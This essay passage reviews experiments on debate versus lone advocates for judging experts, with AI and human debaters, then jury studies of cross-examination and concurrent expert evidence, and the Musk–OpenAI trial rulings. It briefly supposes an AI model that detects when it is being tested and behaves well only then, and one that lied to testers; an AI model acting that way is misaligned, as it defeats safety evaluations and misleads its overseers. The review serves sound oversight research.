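Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the early positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long, which only the experts could read. An expert in a debate could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could recognize them. A lone advocate had twice the space, to keep the amount of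 text per round the same. The judge could comment or ask questions between rounds and decided when to stop.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a lone advocate. If the two formats were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. Lone advocates who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. If right and wrong advocates were equally common, judges must have believed the right ones about 88% of the time, slightly more often than in debates. In that case, nearly all of the benefit of debate came from judges being fooled less often by people defending a wrong answer.

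The judges' confidence tells a worse story about lone advocates than their accuracy does. Michael and colleagues scored each judge with a rule that rewards honest probabilities:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who answers 50% at the start, without hearing any arguments, scores −1. Putting 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15 before the time penalty, and putting 90% on the wrong one scores about −3.3. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 with a lone advocate. Those who heard a lone advocate picked the right answer three times out of four, but would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start. The time penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 points of their poor result, and the rest comes from judges who were too sure of wrong answers.

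The comparison was imperfectly controlled because the researchers added the lone-advocate sessions in June 2023, months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed during the study.

When OpenAI's GPT-4 took the place of the human experts, there was no detectable difference in judges' accuracy, which was 78% in debates and 80% with a lone advocate. As a lone advocate, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. An opponent can add little when judges can already tell that an advocate is misleading them.

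Two 2022 papers by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no significant benefit from debates on the same kind of story. Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons. Those debates lasted one or two turns, so the experts faced at most one rebuttal, and the judges couldn't ask questions. The judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from that than from the experts.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again used AI experts but made them more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and software picked the most convincing one. Twenty-one human judges worked in every format and gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of sessions with a lone advocate. People who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of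 the time.

The researchers read the transcript of every wrong verdict. In 74% of the errors with a lone advocate, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an advocate for the wrong answer. These advocates quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that contradicted it. When judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, they couldn't tell whether any existed, so the advocate's silence was uninformative, as in the disclosure models. In debates, the most common problem was that the expert with the right answer chose poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of the errors. In another 26%, that expert had not replied adequately to the other side. Judges were also inattentive more often in debates, perhaps because they had two arguments to follow. Adding an opponent therefore shifts some of the work of exposing a wrong answer from the judge to the opponent,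 and the judge is more likely to err if the opponent does it badly.

Together, the two studies suggest that an opponent matters more when the speaker is skilled. Khan and colleagues also tested weaker AI models on human judges. These models were less persuasive when they argued alone for a wrong answer, and judges were also less accurate when the models debated. People invited onto large podcasts tend to be good at explaining and persuading, so they are more like the skilled advocates than like GPT-4 in 2023.

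### Contested claims about COVID-19

The debates that Michael and colleagues ran were about obscure science-fiction stories, on which judges were unlikely to have strong views. In 91% of the debates, the judge began within five points of 50%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already disagreed, COVID-19. They recruited 68 Americans as judges. Half had mainstream views, and half were skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges had to decide whether particular claims were true, for example that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital with the disease.

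OpenAI's GPT-4o played the experts. The researchers gave it a pool of web sources to cite, some accurate and some containing misinformation. The judges saw only the experts' arguments. Each session had three rounds and took about eleven minutes. Judges could ask questions, and they gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after the session. The researchers ran 448 debates and 448 sessions with a lone advocate.

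| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a lone advocate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debates made both mainstream and skeptical judges about seven points more accurate. Lone advocates made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges somewhat more accurate. Debate's advantage over a lone advocate was therefore 15 points for mainstream judges and under 5 for skeptical judges, and the smaller advantage could be due to chance. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for each person judging several claims, the difference between the groups could also have been due to chance (p = 0.13), so the result doesn't establish that people with mainstream views have more need of an opponent.

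Accuracy changed little overall with a lone advocate because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Judges who heard an advocate for the right answer went from 62% accuracy to 84%, and those who heard an advocate for the wrong answer fell from 61% to 37%. Of the judges who started out right and heard an advocate for the wrong answer, only 49% kept their answer, while 75% of those who started out wrong and heard an advocate for the right answer switched to it. Lone advocates were persuasive on either side and more persuasive when they were right, but the difference was too small to make listening to them worthwhile when half of them were wrong.

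Debates helped mostly by stopping judges from giving up correct answers. Among judges who began with a correct answer but little confidence in it, 41% abandoned it after hearing a lone advocate, compared with 12% after a debate. Debates had no clear advantage at correcting mistakes. Judges who began very confident in a wrong answer changed their minds in 33% of debates and 42% of sessions with a lone advocate, a difference that could be due to chance. An opponent may give judges reasons to keep a wrong belief as well as a right one.

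Calibration also improved after debates and worsened after a lone advocate. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth, counting a correct answer as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Judges' scores went from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and from 0.266 to 0.335 with a lone advocate. Judges were overconfident to begin with, and only the debates brought their scores below 0.25.

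A serious flaw in the study is that the debates had better judges with more practice. All 68 judges did the lone-advocate sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges don't seem to have known more about COVID-19, since accuracy before the sessions was similar in both formats, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. This could explain some of the ten-point gap in final accuracy, though how much can't be determined from the published figures. Khan and colleagues found a gap of the same size with the same judges working in every format, which makes it less likely that selection explains the whole gap in this study.

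### What an opponent costs a sound expert

The table puts these results in terms of sensitivity and the skepticism effect by showing how often judges ended up agreeing with an expert who was right and with one who was wrong. The 88% figure is again based on the assumption that right and wrong lone advocates were equally common in the story experiment.

| Experiment | Believed an expert who was right | Believed an expert who was wrong | Gap |
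|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human expert alone | 88% | 40% | 48 |
| Stories, human expert with an opponent | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| COVID-19, AI expert alone | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| COVID-19, AI expert with an opponent | 70% | 30% | 40 |

The opponent reduced trust in both kinds of expert, but much more in those who were wrong. The opponent's presence made people somewhat more skeptical in general, and had a larger effect on their sensitivity to which expert was right. On COVID-19, trust in the sound expert still fell by 14 points, compared with 33 for the unsound one.

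Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often lone experts are right. The experimenters fixed the share at half, but real experts mostly say what they believe, and on many subjects they are usually right. If a share *p* of lone advocates is right, the COVID-19 judges' accuracy would be

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

This reaches debate's 70% when *p* is about 0.7. With the human experts in the story experiment, the break-even point is about 0.86. Above these levels, listeners would do better without an opponent, assuming they trusted lone advocates no more than the judges in the experiments did. Listeners who knew that most guests were right would probably trust them more and do better still.

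An AI researcher explaining how companies train their models is probably right well over 86% of the time, and an opponent who contested every sentence would mainly cause confusion. Experts disagree, however, about how likely advanced AI is to escape human control. If experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them must be wrong, the same share as in the experiments. The evidence for adding an opponent is therefore strongest for questions on which experts disagree.

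### Debates with no source text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five conditions, including a debate and a lone advocate. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the experts without a source text that would have given it the answers. This made the experiment closer to public debates about AI, which rarely come with verified quotations from a text that both sides have read. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could improve with practice.

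Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a change unlikely to be chance (p = .028). With a lone advocate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while judges became more confident. The debate group's improvement is less impressive than it looks because the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final score was about nine points higher than the lone-advocate group's, but with only 80 or 90 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having subject experts check them. The study is an encouraging sign that debate can help without a hidden text, but it isn't conclusive.

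| Experiment | Evidence the experts could offer | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after lone advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Verified quotations, though it used few | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations, some to misinformation | 70% | 60% |
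| Carro and colleagues | No source text | 58% | 49% |

Apart from the GPT-4 result, debate beats a lone advocate by around ten points in every comparison, but both formats are less accurate where the evidence is weaker. The evidence may not be the cause, because the studies used different questions and judges. Debate's overall accuracy matters to a listener as much as its lead. A win raises even odds to about 7:1 if the winning side is right 88% of the time, but only to about 1.4:1 if it is right 58% of the time. A listener therefore has good reason to remain unsure after a debate like the ones Carro and colleagues staged.

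Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the debate in small groups afterward, but accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%. A vote among judges who had not conferred was more accurate than a single judge, and giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65%.

One experiment had no lone advocate, but it shows how much style can matter even when an opponent can reply. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI-written debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or to exploit the pull of first impressions. Verdicts moved 8.6 points toward the rewritten side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. That shift is nearly as large as debate's advantage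 over a lone advocate in the other studies. Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used these techniques. Ordinary speakers may gain less from them, because the researchers kept only the rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge.

Judges in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

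### From the laboratory to AI risk

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which side was right and chose questions that someone with the right source could settle. In the story experiments, one expert always argued for the correct answer and had a text that could prove it. When Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about extinction, neither has such a text, and nobody can check whether the audience's verdict is correct. Debate may help people with questions like this, but experiments of this kind could not show it.

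Some narrower disputes about AI, such as whether anyone told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, resemble the story experiments. But debaters in all the experiments had equal access to the evidence, whereas an outside critic without the company's logs would be like a debater who hadn't been allowed to read the story.

Verified quotations contributed much to the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, an expert with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right, and the judge would have no way of knowing. When they removed quotations in a test with AI judges, accuracy fell. In a survey, 81% of the human judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. Liu and colleagues found something similar in the detective stories, where participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with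 46% for the rest, though this doesn't prove that looking at the evidence made the difference. When a speaker on a stage cites a safety test from memory, the audience has no verified text to rely on. Organizers could get closer to the experiments by asking both sides for their documents in advance and showing the relevant passages on a screen.

The judges were also unusually careful, so someone listening to a debate while driving will miss more than they did. Researchers paid the judges and often screened them. Khan and colleagues dropped nine of their thirty recruits after a trial period, and Liu and colleagues excluded people who read too fast. Even so, Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a quarter of these wrong decisions, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could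 reply to the other.

All the arguments were written, so the judges could reread them. In the story debates, the screen also listed the quotations in story order. The judges had no voices, faces or reputations to go by. The audience at a spoken debate between famous people has more distractions and can't go back, and these experiments can't show how much of debate's advantage would remain in that setting.

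The lone-advocate condition also differs from an interview. A consultant who answers the judge's questions is more like an interview guest than someone giving a speech, but the judge is both host and audience and can pursue whatever seems doubtful, while a podcast listener has to rely on the host to ask. One version of the experiment by Khan and colleagues was closer to a podcast, with GPT-4-Turbo questioning the advocate and a human judge reading the transcript afterward. Debate did better than this version too, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But GPT-4-Turbo had not read the story either, so it was like a host with no background in the subject. A host who knew the source as well as the guest did might have drawn out the missing evidence.

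Judges in the story experiment also knew that a lone advocate might be deceiving them, and told Michael and colleagues that this made those sessions harder to judge. Podcast fans seldom start out suspecting a guest they like of deception, so a mistaken guest may mislead them more than a mistaken advocate misled the judges.

Many people who follow the argument about AI hear the two sides on different days. They may listen to Hinton for two hours one week and LeCun the next. None of these experiments had judges hear two lone advocates in succession, so the results can't separate the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of hearing them answer each other. The null results from Parrish and colleagues are weak evidence that rebuttal matters, because their judges heard both sides with little or no reply and did no better than without them. But those judges had also seen the story, so whether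 two separate interviews help a listener as much as a debate is still untested.

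## Cross-examination of experts and what jurors learn from it

In cross-examination, the opponent chooses the topics and the expert has to answer or visibly refuse, whereas debaters can steer away from their weakest points. Lawyers have great faith in the method, and psychologists have spent about thirty years testing whether it helps jurors judge scientific experts. Their experiments concern courtroom science, such as bite marks and intelligence tests, rather than AI, but they are still relevant because jurors are also lay judges.

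### How a cross-examiner questions an expert

An AI company's head of safety might testify that, according to the company's tests, its new model does not deceive users. The opposing lawyer would then question her.

The cross-examining lawyer asks the expert closed, leading questions, which she can only confirm or deny. He asks "You designed the test yourself, didn't you?" rather than "Why do you trust the test?", which would let her give a speech. He also puts only one fact in each question, so that jurors can see which question she avoids. If he asked all at once whether she had designed the test herself, run it in a hurry and used an old version of the model, she could deny the hurry and leave the rest unanswered.

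Suppose the cross-examiner has an e-mail from March in which the witness called the test "too easy". If he produces it at once, she may say that she meant a different test, or that she has since changed her mind. So he first gets her to agree that the company has only ever had one such test, that she thought it demanding in March, and that her opinion has never changed. When he then reads out the e-mail, she has already ruled out both innocent explanations. Lawyers call an e-mail like this a prior inconsistent statement.

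Next he asks how many conversations the test covered, whether anyone outside the company checked the results, and which parts of her conclusion rest on her own judgment. Then he asks about money. *Black Robes and White Coats*, an article for doctors who testify, warns that jurors may be startled to learn that expert witnesses, unlike witnesses to the facts, are paid.

Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, notes that trial manuals tell lawyers to get helpful admissions from a witness as well as to discredit her. The most useful admission may be what would change her mind. If she says a single deception found by an outside tester would, the lawyer knows what to look for. If she says nothing would, jurors learn that her opinion doesn't depend on the tests she has been describing.

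One built-in limit of cross-examination is that a true answer can mislead when the witness has no chance to explain it. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI company's expert, "Your model lied to testers forty times, didn't it?" The true answer may be yes, even if the forty lies came from a million conversations and the company has since fixed the cause. The expert has to wait to explain this until her own side's lawyer asks about it, in what courts call redirect examination.

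Another limit of cross-examination is that it can expose flaws in a theory but can't build one. Showing that a test for deception was worthless doesn't show that the model deceives anyone. Someone who heard skilled lawyers cross-examine both Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun might learn the gaps in each man's argument without getting a clear account of what either expects to happen, or why.

### Why courts trust it

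John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Supreme Court justices have repeated the line in several opinions.

The US Supreme Court relied on cross-examination in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and the dispute was over which scientific evidence a jury could hear. The justices told federal judges to admit expert evidence only if it was relevant and scientifically reliable. They thought cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof would give jurors enough protection against any weak science that was still admitted, and called these "the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence".

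Instructions on the burden of proof set how sure jurors must be before accepting a claim, but don't make them better at telling good science from bad. Jurors may not even understand the instructions. Austin cites a survey of people called for jury duty in which fewer than a third of those serving on criminal cases knew which side had to prove its case.

Cross-examination could do more, but only if the lawyer notices the flaw, asks about it, and gets an answer that jurors understand.

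### Whether the questioner finds the flaw

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Margaret Bull Kovera, the psychologist behind much of this research, describes an experiment on lawyers. She and her colleagues gave them a summary of a study that an expert planned to present in a sexual harassment case. Some lawyers read about a sound study. Others read about one that lacked a control group (a comparison group not exposed to the thing under study), had a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result), or involved a researcher who knew what result to expect and could have influenced it.

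The quality of the study did not affect the lawyers' plans. Ninety-five percent said they would try to have the testimony excluded, and they were as likely to question the validity of the sound study as that of the flawed ones. If lawyers behave this way in court, jurors can learn about a study's quality only from the expert's answers, not from the fact that a lawyer attacked it.

In a later experiment, 95 lawyers read about an intelligence test. They rated it lower when its results were less consistent, but Austin reports that they didn't write questions that would have exposed the problem. The 111 judges in the same project were as willing to admit the weaker testing as the stronger.

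### Whether jurors understand the answer

Experimenters can avoid the lawyers' failings by writing the questions themselves. The most informative experiments vary both the questions and the quality of the expert's science.

Austin and Kovera tested whether cross-examination helps jurors recognize a flawed study. Student mock jurors heard an expert on eyewitness identification describe a study that either had a control group or lacked one. A lawyer then either attacked her credentials or questioned her at length about the study's methods. Students who heard the attack on her credentials rated both versions of the study highly, while those who heard the detailed questions rated the version with the control group higher. This was the first clear evidence that cross-examination can help jurors recognize weak scientific evidence, as the Supreme Court expected. However, Austin points out that a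 missing control group is one of the easier flaws to spot, and that psychology students may have had some training in spotting it.

In 1999, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert tested whether student jurors would notice a flaw that is harder to spot, weak *construct validity*. Construct validity is how well a study measures what it is supposed to measure. The students heard a psychologist testify in a hostile workplace case, and the construct validity of her research was either strong or weak. Some heard her questioned about her methods, and others about her qualifications. Neither the quality of the research nor the questions about it affected how valid the students thought it was. They relied on simpler cues, such as whether other scientists generally accepted the work and whether the people studied resembled the workers in the case.

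Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable* summarizes a 2019 paper in which Jacqueline Austin, by then publishing as Chorn, and Kovera tested two more flaws. In a simulated trial, 192 mock jurors heard a psychologist testify about a child's intelligence. In some versions she had used a less reliable test, in others she had known what score to expect, and in others neither was true. Under informed cross-examination, she stated how reliable the test was and, if she had known what score to expect, admitted that her expectations could have made the result invalid. Jurors who heard these answers were no better at telling good testing from bad.

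Questions about bias had more effect in an experiment with people waiting for jury duty at a county courthouse. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, had 225 of them read about an extortion case in which the attacker had bitten a bar owner. A dental expert testified that the bite mark matched the suspect's teeth. In some versions, the defense lawyer asked ten questions about how much the match depended on interpretation. The expert admitted that his field had no formal rules for declaring a match, and that one measurement of the suspect's teeth was four millimeters off, which he attributed to stretched skin. When the lawyer asked, "So it's a match because you say it's a match?", the expert said yes.

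The versions also differed in what the expert knew of the police file, which described the suspect as a gang member who kept escaping punishment. In one version, the laboratory had kept this description from him until he finished. In another, he had seen it but said he had ignored it. In a third, he had taken it into account to see the "big picture", and in a fourth, nobody mentioned it. Jurors found him less credible, and were less likely to convict, when he admitted the subjectivity or his exposure to the file than when the lawyers raised neither issue. They trusted him most when the laboratory had kept the file from him, so the questions helped them distinguish a careful procedure from a careless one.

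*Individual versus group decision making* directly compared questions about the science with questions about the scientist. In the study, 192 students sat in 32 juries of six and listened to a case about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's colon cancer. One expert had run a sound experiment on rats. The other had run one without a control group, had dosed the rats in an unrealistic way and had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker experiment. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6.

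| Questions the jurors heard | Strong expert, before and after discussion | Weak expert, before and after discussion | Gap, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and fees only | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 | −0.24 → 0.40 |
| Credentials, fees and flaws | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 | 0.07 → 1.55 |

Students who heard only about credentials and fees initially rated the weaker expert higher on average. Questions about flaws widened the gap in favor of the stronger expert, mostly after the jurors had discussed the case. Perhaps students who understood the flaws explained them to the rest. If so, someone who listens to an interview or a hearing alone may learn much less from good questions than a jury does.

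But only the weaker expert faced questions about his methods. The experiment shows that jurors can use accurate criticism, but it didn't test whether they can tell it from equally confident criticism of a sound study. Jurors in real trials will probably hear plenty of both kinds of criticism, given the lawyers who attacked good and bad studies alike.

### Which flaws get through

| What was wrong | Did questions about it help jurors tell sound work from flawed? |
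|---|---|
| No control group | Yes |
| No control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review | Yes, mainly after discussion |
| Bite-mark expert knew damaging facts about the suspect | Yes |
| Intelligence tester knew what score to expect | No |
| Test gave less consistent results | No |
| Study did not measure what it was supposed to measure | No |

Questioning conveys simple flaws and obvious bias better than subtle problems of method. But the bite-mark expert and the intelligence tester had much the same problem, since both knew something that could have influenced their results. Jurors appreciated the danger only in the bite-mark case, perhaps because it is easier to imagine. Anyone can see how hearing that a suspect is a gangster might influence a man comparing tooth marks, especially after he has admitted that the match is his own judgment. An intelligence test produces a score, and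 few people would guess that the tester's expectations could change it.

If so, a questioner needs to show jurors, in terms they already understand, how a flaw could have produced the wrong answer. This is a problem for arguments about AI safety tests, where the most serious doubt is often about construct validity. If a model can detect when it is being tested and behaves well only then, the test doesn't measure how it will behave after release. The audience will probably not follow a question about the test's "validity". Comparing the test to a restaurant inspection announced a week in advance has a better chance of working, although no experiment has tried this with AI.

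### Questions that damage any expert

Attacking an expert's credibility can be effective even when the accusation is unsupported. In an experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders that Austin describes, students read about a rape trial in which the lawyer began by attacking the credibility of either the victim or a psychological expert. The witness admitted the accusation or denied it, or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The students thought less of the expert in all three cases, but they didn't think less of the victim. Austin suggests that they felt able to judge the victim's testimony for themselves but relied on cues about the person when judging the expert. If that is right, innuendo does the most harm when listeners know the least about the subject.

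*Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025) reports an experiment on testimony by examiners who compare marks on bullets and cartridges to decide whether a particular gun fired them. In the experiment, jurors became less certain of the evidence after a cross-examination that mentioned scientific criticism of the field. Their certainty did not recover after a redirect examination pointed out that courts routinely accept such evidence.

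The jurors may have been right to ignore the reply, because the criticism is real and the fact that courts routinely admit a technique is a poor answer to it. So the finding doesn't necessarily show a failure of the format. But it should worry an expert who has to wait for a friendly question later to answer fully.

CSAFE, a US research center for forensic statistics, summarizes an earlier study of firearms testimony in which cross-examination did not consistently lead jurors to discount the examiner's conclusions. Neither study compared a sound technique with a flawed one, so neither can show whether cross-examination helps jurors tell the two apart (sensitivity) or makes them doubt expert testimony in general (skepticism).

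### When the opponent is another expert

The Supreme Court also expected jurors to benefit from hearing an opposing expert. Most experiments have found that hearing one instead makes jurors more skeptical of the experts on both sides.

In 2008 Levett and Kovera sent community members a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial. Depending on the version, the defense expert's research was sound, lacked a control group or had a confound. Some jurors read no opposing expert, some read one who ignored the research methods, and some read one who criticized them. Jurors convicted more often when there was an opposing expert, whether or not the research was sound and whether or not the opponent criticized its methods. In their follow-up experiment a year later, about sexual harassment, an opponent who explained the missing control group helped jurors rate the sound research above the flawed research,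 but their verdicts didn't reflect the difference.

An opposing expert can undo what the first expert taught jurors. In research by Cutler and Penrod that Austin recounts, one expert on eyewitness memory made jurors more sensitive to whether a witness had seen the crime under good or bad conditions. When a second expert stressed the limitations of the first one's research, jurors became more skeptical of the eyewitness and less sensitive to the conditions. Devenport and Cutler later found that an opposing expert also lowered people's opinion of psychology as a science.

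Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, traces the skepticism to two mental shortcuts. Jurors who see two experts disagree conclude that both are hired guns and that scientists have reached no consensus. The second conclusion is wrong when the question is settled, and Neil Levy worried that staged debates would lead audiences to the same mistake.

These results look like the reverse of those from the AI debate experiments, where an opponent improved judges' discernment. Two differences between the tasks may explain this. The debate judges had to choose one of two answers even if they distrusted both debaters, whereas jurors who distrust both experts can ignore them and decide on the rest of the evidence. In the story debates, each side could also show the judge a passage that the software had verified, while an expert who says that a study needed a control group is asking jurors to trust another claim.

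The exception among the jury studies supports this reading. According to Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science, an opposing expert helped jurors judge the evidence when the expert used a visual demonstration to show them how each flaw undermined the conclusion. The jurors could then follow the reasoning themselves without having to choose whom to believe.

### Whether the experiments were fair to the method

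Defenders of cross-examination can reply that nobody has tested it at its best, and Chorn and Kovera acknowledge that their questioning may have been ineffective. Still, they found it unclear what else a lawyer could have added, since their expert explained both concepts, applied them to her own test and admitted its weakness. A better defense is that the flaw in the expert's test was mild. Jurors heard that its reliability was average, not excellent, and it isn't obvious that they should have trusted it much less.

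Another objection is that many of the experiments left out deliberation. The researchers who studied the 32 juries think this could explain why earlier teams found that questioning didn't help, and their own figures make this credible. But they did not test the subtle flaws that jurors had missed in earlier experiments, so deliberation might not have helped jurors catch those.

Many experiments also use short scripts or written transcripts, which may make cross-examination look less effective than it is in court, where a lawyer may have hours and many documents and jurors can watch the witness hesitate. Artificial conditions can also make it look more effective. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a review of research on rape trials, describes an experiment in which cross-examination cancelled out the effect of an expert's testimony. Critics said the questioning went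 beyond what a real court would accept. When experimenters write the questions, the lawyer always knows where the flaw in the testimony is, which real lawyers often don't.

Some evidence suggests that hostile questioning holds jurors' attention. Brekke and colleagues compared experts hired and questioned by lawyers with court-appointed experts questioned by a judge. Jurors remembered more of the testimony and found the trial more interesting when lawyers did the questioning. Because the study changed both the expert and the questioner, either change could explain the result. Austin varied only whether a judge or a lawyer asked the informed questions about the intelligence test, and neither helped jurors evaluate the test.

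Experiments on jurors also don't measure any effect cross-examination has on experts before they testify. Thompson and Scurich suggest that forensic scientists can protect themselves from questions about bias by keeping irrelevant information away from whoever makes the comparison. A laboratory that expects such questions therefore has a reason to improve its procedure. Similarly, if an AI company expected someone to ask its safety chief under oath who had checked its safety tests, it would have a reason to let an outsider check them. The public would benefit from that check even if nobody watching the hearing understood the answer.

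### Experts who question each other

Some courts in Australia and Canada use a procedure formally called *concurrent expert evidence*, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. Each side still hires its own expert, but the lawyers lose much of their control. Before the trial, the two experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint report listing where they agree and disagree. At the trial, the judge announces the points of agreement. The experts then testify together about their disagreements, explaining their views and questioning each other. Afterward, the judge and the lawyers ask their own questions.

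In principle, this fixes several weaknesses of cross-examination. The questioner knows the subject, and the person answering can give context and set out a positive theory. The joint report may be the most useful part for a lay judge, because it includes concessions that the experts had reason to withhold.

The procedure has rarely been used with juries. The Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016) notes that it is common in Australia but that courts there don't use it in jury trials, and cites only a few American cases. Nobody had yet studied the results in the United States. Psychologists have since run at least two experiments, and neither is very encouraging.

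Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) tested whether experts become less partisan when they write a joint report and testify together. Clinicians and advanced students, assigned to the prosecution or the defense according to their existing attitudes, evaluated whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Some of them then did this joint work. Prosecution experts rated the defendant as far more responsible than defense experts did, by almost two standard deviations, and working together did not narrow the gap. Only 48 of the 93 participants got as far as testifying, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Most AI researchers who take part in public debates also hold their views beforehand, and an hour of shared discussion would be unlikely to bring them closer to agreement.

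In *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018) showed 150 people from a jury pool an insanity case with either concurrent or traditional expert testimony. Concurrent testimony made experts who favored the defense seem more credible, but jurors understood the testimony no better and reached much the same verdicts. Their existing views of the insanity defense affected their comprehension, their opinion of the experts and their verdicts more than the format did. The researchers did not set a sound expert against a flawed one, so it remains unknown whether jurors can pick the better expert more easily when the two question each other.

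## AI figures questioned under oath

In April and May 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman answered hostile questions under oath in a federal court in Oakland, California. Both men had warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, and each faced skilled lawyers who had his old emails and statements. But the jurors heard almost nothing that tested those warnings. The judge limited the questions to the legal dispute, and neither side had much to gain from arguing that AI is safe.

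### What the case was about

Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk gave it $38 million over several years, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He left the board in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the next year, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it by 2023.

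Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching a charitable trust, which means diverting a charity's assets from their intended purpose. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit business and make OpenAI and Microsoft hand over as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his gifts had no conditions attached and that he had supported a for-profit subsidiary himself. They also said he had sued too late and was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

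None of these points depends on whether AI could kill everyone. OpenAI could have broken its promises even if AI is harmless.

### What the judge let the jury hear

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers settled most of the limits in March, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Several of her rulings depended on the rules for hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts distrust hearsay largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who said it.

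| What one side wanted to use | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion that AI is transformative and carries substantial risks | Allowed | It related directly to Musk's theory of the case |
| Expert opinion that companies have strong incentives to pursue advanced AI despite the risks | Allowed | The expert had long experience and cited evidence of huge investments |
| Expert opinion that AI's risks could become catastrophic | Excluded | It relied on other people's probabilities |
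| Musk's involvement in xAI | Allowed, within limits | It bore on his credibility and financial incentives |
| Musk's trip to the Burning Man festival in 2017 | Allowed | It bore on how closely he followed negotiations that year |
| A former OpenAI executive's posts about why he left | Excluded | They were hearsay |
| A law firm's findings on Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 | Excluded | They would have required a "mini-trial" on the investigation |

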